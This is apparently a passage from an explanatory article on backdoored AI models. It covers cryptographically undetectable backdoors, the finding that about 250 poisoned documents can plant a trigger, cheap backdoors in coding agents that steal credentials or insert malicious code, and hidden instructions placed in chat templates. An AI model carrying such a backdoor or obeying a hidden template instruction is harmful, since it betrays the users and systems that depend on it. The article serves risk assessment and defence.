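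The researchers also ran three detection methods on six models. Neural Cleanse and ABS cleared all six. MNTD strongly flagged the two models built on a network called BiT but mostly cleared the other four. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes these results to scanning the models before adaptation. In the paper, however, the methods scanned models that already had their learned prompts. The backdoor was no longer dormant by then, so dormancy can't explain why the methods missed it.

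The attacker also has to anticipate the user's task fairly well. When Yang and colleagues prepared the backdoor with photographs of faces and then adapted the model to recognise animals and vehicles, the trigger still worked 79% of the time. But accuracy on clean images was only 11.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories, so a user would have rejected the model. Help Net Security reports no known use of the attack in deployed systems.

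### What "undetectable" means in theory

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Let *h* be an honestly trained model, *h*′ a backdoored one and *D* any efficient test. The backdoor is undetectable if the difference

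|P[*D* flags *h*′] − P[*D* flags *h*]|

is negligible, so that the test flags backdoored models hardly more often than clean ones.

In the black-box version of the result, the tester can submit inputs and see the outputs but cannot inspect the model. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding such an input by trial would require forging a signature. This works for any classifier, provided that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A tester who can read the weights might still find the signature check, because the construction does not disguise it.

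In the white-box version, the tester also sees the weights and the training data. The proof for this version covers only networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The attacker tampers with the random numbers in a way that no efficient test can recognise without the key. The proof depends on certain problems being hard to solve. For one type of network, these are problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and for another, a problem about finding hidden patterns in random data.

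These proofs rule out a general test that could clear every possible model, but they don't show that the backdoors people plant in practice escape detection. Current language and image models have many layers, all of them trained, and the attacks in the earlier sections used poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves think data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces, and Microsoft's scanner found such traces in most of the models it tested.

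*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives another reason why the limit may not apply to poisoned data. If an attacker's poisoned examples teach a model to distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and expect a similarly accurate detector. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

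Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that followed a secret numerical rule. With a simple rule, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85 to 93%. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

The proof is of limited use to someone who has just downloaded a model, because the defender starts with inputs already labelled as triggered or clean. In one experiment, Kaneko got the labels by reconstructing the trigger, but that search used the attacker's output, which was already known. The guarantee also covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the poisoned training examples, so it does not extend to unseen tasks. It does not cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, which anyone who uploads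 a model can do. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

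## What should someone who downloads a pretrained model conclude?

No available test can show that a downloaded model has no backdoor, so users have to judge the risk mainly from where the model came from and what they will use it for. A download can cause harm in four ways. The developer may be dishonest, or an honest developer may have trained the model on poisoned data. Someone else may have altered an honest developer's model and published the result. Or the weights may be harmless but come with files that contain malware.

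### A dishonest developer

A dishonest developer, like the company that trains a loan model for a bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example, controls the training data, the training and the files that users receive. It can poison as many tasks as it likes, or add triggered examples with normal answers so that the backdoor doesn't affect tasks where someone might notice it. Users also have no clean version for comparison, whereas someone who suspects that a copy of Painter has been altered can test it against the original.

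An employee with access to the training could do much the same without the developer's knowledge.

### An honest developer with poisoned data

Language models learn from huge amounts of public web text, which anyone, including an attacker, can add to. Earlier studies of this risk assumed the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

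In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text and ran each setting three times, training 72 models in all.

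The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as the tokens in a text become less predictable:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability of each token. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 at the end of training in all four model sizes, while 100 documents were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

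The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

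The main result covers a narrow behaviour that Anthropic describes as low-stakes. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In the German experiment, more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Some pretraining backdoors did survive later clean training in Hu and colleagues' agents, but there the poison was 0.1% of the text.

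The study also doesn't show which tasks the trigger can disrupt. In the main experiments, the researchers added the trigger to 300 excerpts of ordinary text and had the models continue them. Gibberish can replace the answer to any request, so this kind of backdoor might also spoil translations and summaries, but the researchers didn't test that.

An attacker can easily write 250 documents, but Anthropic considers getting them into the training data the main obstacle. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer. Getting malicious text into the training data is possible, however. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* cites a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could potentially alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

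### A stranger who alters and republishes a model

A stranger doesn't need access to the developer's data, only a copy of the open weights and a little further training.

Several people have recently shown that poisoning a model is cheap. Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, used ten poisoned examples to make an open-weight model write code with a serious vulnerability. Digital Trends reports that the work took about an hour and cost less than $100. It also reports that larger models were easier to compromise, though other studies do not consistently support this.

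Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes backdooring a small Qwen model and running it in an unmodified agent harness. slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* reports a similar demonstration by the security company ProjectDiscovery, which spent less than $50 on a 7-billion-parameter model. In a coding agent, that model handled requests normally until a trigger phrase made it steal credentials.

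AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five altered models that put malicious code in every output when the author asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The models looked normal on every other task the author tried. The user's own project sets off the backdoor, so no outsider has to slip a trigger word into the input.

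*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* is the most relevant to carry-over between tasks. It describes a model trained to behave as if its system prompt contained an additional, hidden instruction to favour a particular web domain. When asked to write a web page, the model includes a malicious script. When asked to screen emails for fraud, it treats messages from that domain as safe. The training took fewer than 100 example prompts and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A hidden instruction can apply to more tasks than a link between a trigger and the label "negative", which makes sense only in some. Two examples can't establish how reliably this works, but they suggest that an attacker could get a suitable output in each task without poisoning all of them.

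Most of these demonstrations come from companies that sell security products or services and so have a commercial reason to stress the danger. The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) is based on an announcement by another such company, so it does not independently confirm that company's claims. The low costs are still plausible, since Sun and colleagues also used only ten poisoned examples.

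Altering a model is only half of the attack, though. The stranger also has to persuade other people to download it.

### Malware in the files around the weights

An attacker who hides malware in the files that accompany a model needs an account on a model-sharing site and ordinary malicious software, but no knowledge of machine learning. This is the kind of attack people have found in public repositories.

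In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described a malicious copy of an OpenAI release. The real model, Privacy Filter, finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). The attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to run a script. On Windows computers, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

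The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, thinks those numbers were almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two formulaic patterns. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that a model is trustworthy. Hugging Face removed the repository, and HiddenLayer linked six others to a nearly identical script.

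*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a later, much larger search in November, which covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. All five contained models in GGUF, a file format that people use to run language models on their own computers. They had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November. The count had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face took the models down, according to *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃), a report for the Hong Kong outlet HK01.

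Two of the models had a Windows trojan (a malicious program in disguise) at the end of the file, after the weights, in a part that model-loading software does not read. The attackers later changed the chat template, the small program that turns a conversation into the text the model receives. The new template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command that would start the trojan. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) points out that chatting with the model did not infect the computer, because the user still had to run the command.

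The other three models targeted agents. If the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a hidden instruction to download and run a script.

A hidden instruction in a model's chat template can look to the user just like a backdoor with a trigger, although the weights are clean. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* that an attacker can create such a backdoor without any access to training. The software applies the template to every conversation, so the trigger does not have to carry over from a poisoned task to a new one. But a template is readable text, so this backdoor is much easier to find than one in the weights, and a user can remove it by replacing the template.

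Attackers sometimes use model-hosting sites to spread malware disguised as something other than a model. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the security company JFrog found at least 3,501 Hugging Face pages that led people to malware disguised as tools for the game Roblox.

### Have attackers put backdoors in published weights?

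All of these incidents depended on scripts, templates or other files. None is a confirmed case of an attacker planting a backdoor in the weights of a public model. PoisonGPT, which AISLE gives as its example from the wild, was a demonstration. Some published models contain backdoors, such as GAPERON, whose developers planted two harmless ones.

The incidents are only weak evidence that malicious backdoors in weights are rare. Düzgün's scanning tool checks for suspicious templates and hidden data without running the model. A model with a backdoor in its weights would pass, because its file is valid and contains nothing extra. The five malicious repositories amount to about one in 650,000, but that rate covers only attacks the tool can find.

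Victims are also more likely to notice malware than a backdoored model. A stolen password or an emptied cryptocurrency wallet gives them a reason to investigate, and the malicious program remains as evidence. If a backdoored model mislabels a review or writes one vulnerable line of code, the result looks like an ordinary mistake.

Attackers may have had little reason so far to put backdoors in model weights. A malicious script can steal passwords as soon as it runs, while a backdoor in the weights works only if someone uses the model in a way the attacker can exploit. This may change as more people give models access to their files and accounts.

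### What hashes, signatures, file formats and training records prove

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that language models need protection against tampering from development through deployment, and no single measure covers every stage.

A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, making a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. If the hash of a download matches the one the developer published, the user has the developer's file. This check only works if the hash comes from a source the attacker doesn't control, since the people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have published correct hashes of their own files.

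With the two models that had the Windows trojan, a user who had recorded the hash of an early version and rejected any file that didn't match would have avoided the altered template. But this check would not have caught the trojan, because the early version already contained it and its hash would have matched.

A digital signature connects the hash to a publisher. The developer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key approved exactly these files, but it doesn't show how the model behaves. A developer who didn't know that the training data included 250 poisoned documents would still sign the resulting model.

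| Source of the harm | What the attacker needs | Does the original developer's signature rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest developer | Control of the training or the release | No |
| Poisoned training data | A way to get examples into the data | No |
| Altered and republished model | A copy of the weights, some training and willing downloaders | Yes |
| Malware in other files | An account on a sharing site and willing downloaders | Yes, if the signature covers every file |

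The last two answers assume that the attacker has not stolen the developer's key and that the developer's own files were clean.

A safe file format, such as the common weight format Safetensors, limits what a file can do when the user opens it. The Safetensors loader rejects any file that contains data beyond the weights and their description, so an attacker can't append a trojan as in the GGUF models. Düzgün notes that an attacker can still alter the chat template, which sits in a separate file. The format also can't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because backdoored weights are still valid numbers.

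Training records can show what went into a model and give outsiders a chance to look for poison. The developers of Pythia, the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the German experiment, published their code, many intermediate versions of the model, and the internal state of the training algorithm, so the researchers could resume its pretraining under the original conditions. Records this complete would also let someone check a developer's account by repeating part of the training, though few users could afford to repeat all of it.

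Even accurate records do not rule out poisoned data. Finding 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens is difficult, and some training data that leads to a backdoor looks harmless, as in Betley and colleagues' *Terminator* experiment. A dishonest developer may also falsify the records.

### What carry-over between tasks adds to the risk

A backdoor in a downloaded model may affect a user's unusual task even if no attacker targeted that task. In Tk-Instruct and Painter, backdoors carried over to tasks absent from training.

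Testing or fine-tuning a downloaded model only on one's own task gives limited assurance that it has no backdoor. This matters most when people later use the model for new tasks. For example, a shop may carefully test a model on sorting reviews, then use it to answer customers' emails without testing it again.

But a backdoor in the weights does not always lead to harm. A simple way to think about the risk is

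risk = *b* × *r* × *c*

where *b* is the probability that the model has a backdoor, *r* is the probability that the trigger then reaches an input, and *c* is the probability that the trigger works on the user's task. The expected loss also depends on what the attacker's output can do. A spoiled film recommendation costs very little, while an unauthorised payment may cost a great deal.

The studies of carry-over are about *c*, and their results were mixed. The trigger reached the unseen task in four of Abad and colleagues' 13 models (31%). The researchers chose which tasks to poison and how much poison to use, so this figure is not an estimate for the models people download.

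Suppose a user sets *c* at 0.3. Because *c* can't be higher than 1, the true risk is at most about 3.3 times the estimate if the other two numbers are right. A mistake about *r* can matter far more. If the user expects the trigger in one input in a million, but an attacker can send it at will, the risk for an input the attacker sends is a million times the estimate.

The serious mistake is to set *c* to zero because nobody poisoned the user's own task. Once the user allows for some carry-over, the exact value of *c* usually matters less than who can write the text that reaches the model and what the model can do in response.

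Some triggers, such as the year in *Sleeper Agents* or work on the Linux kernel in AISLE's demonstration, reach the model without an attacker's help. If a user's normal inputs contain such a trigger, *r* is close to 1 even when no outsider can send the model anything.

### A developer's original release used on private data

Suppose a law firm wants to summarise its contracts. It downloads a model from an established developer, checks that the signature covers all the files, and runs the model on a computer with no internet connection.

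The signature makes an altered copy or tampered files unlikely. The firm still has to trust the developer's intentions and accept that someone may have poisoned the training data. Testing the model on a few hundred contracts can't rule out a backdoor from either source, but it is worth doing to check whether the summaries are good.

A rare trigger phrase would have to appear in one of the contracts. An attacker might be able to insert it, since the other side's lawyers may have written half of the text, but the attacker would need to know the trigger and have a reason to think that the firm uses this model. A trigger such as a particular year could appear in a contract without an attacker adding it.

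The effect on the firm is also limited because the model produces text for a lawyer to read and can't send documents out or run commands. Gibberish would be obvious, but the omission of an important clause would be harder to spot, so a lawyer should check the original whenever an omission could do serious harm. A summary from another developer's model may help reveal omissions, although both models may have learned from the same poisoned web pages.

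With those checks, using the model is reasonable. A backdoor could carry over to tasks absent from training, so the firm can't dismiss the risk just because contract summaries are an unlikely target. But that possibility isn't much reason to avoid the model.

### An anonymous derivative model in an agent

Now suppose a software team finds a modified version of the same model from an unknown account. The uploader claims that it writes better code and refuses fewer requests. The team wants to use it in an agent that reads web pages and bug reports, edits the team's programs and runs commands.

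The original developer's signature does not cover changed weights from an unknown account. A signature from that account would prove only that its owner published them. The original model's training data may have contained poison, and the account's owner may have added a backdoor or put malware in the files. Scanning the files and reading the chat template can reduce the risk from malware, but neither step examines the weights.

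The model may look attractive in the team's own tests. It could do better than the original on the task that the attacker poisoned, as most of Kandpal and colleagues' backdoored models did.

An attacker can deliver the trigger by posting it in a public bug report or on a web page that the agent is likely to read. The agent may then take it through many different tasks as it summarises the report, searches the code, plans a change and writes a test. If the trigger had an independent probability *c* of working on each of *n* tasks, the probability that it would work on at least one would be

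1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*

If the chance *c* that a backdoor reaches any given task is 0.3, and tasks are affected independently, the chance that it reaches at least one of ten tasks is 97%. The true figure is probably lower, because similar tasks tend to be affected together. Still, a backdoor with patchy reach is much more dangerous in an agent than in a model that only summarises contracts, because the agent does more kinds of task and can act on the attacker's output before anyone reads it.

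The team should not rely on this model for such work. If the original release is good enough, using it avoids the risk the stranger adds. The team could also fine-tune the original, but only on data it has reason to trust. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets, like altered models, can lead to the execution of an attacker's code.

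If the team needs the derivative model anyway, it should run the agent in an isolated environment with no passwords and as little network access as the work allows. 黃 advises users to turn off any setting that lets an agent run commands without confirmation. This would help against an obvious command to download a script, but less against a subtle flaw in a long code change. The team would have to review that code as carefully as code from a stranger.
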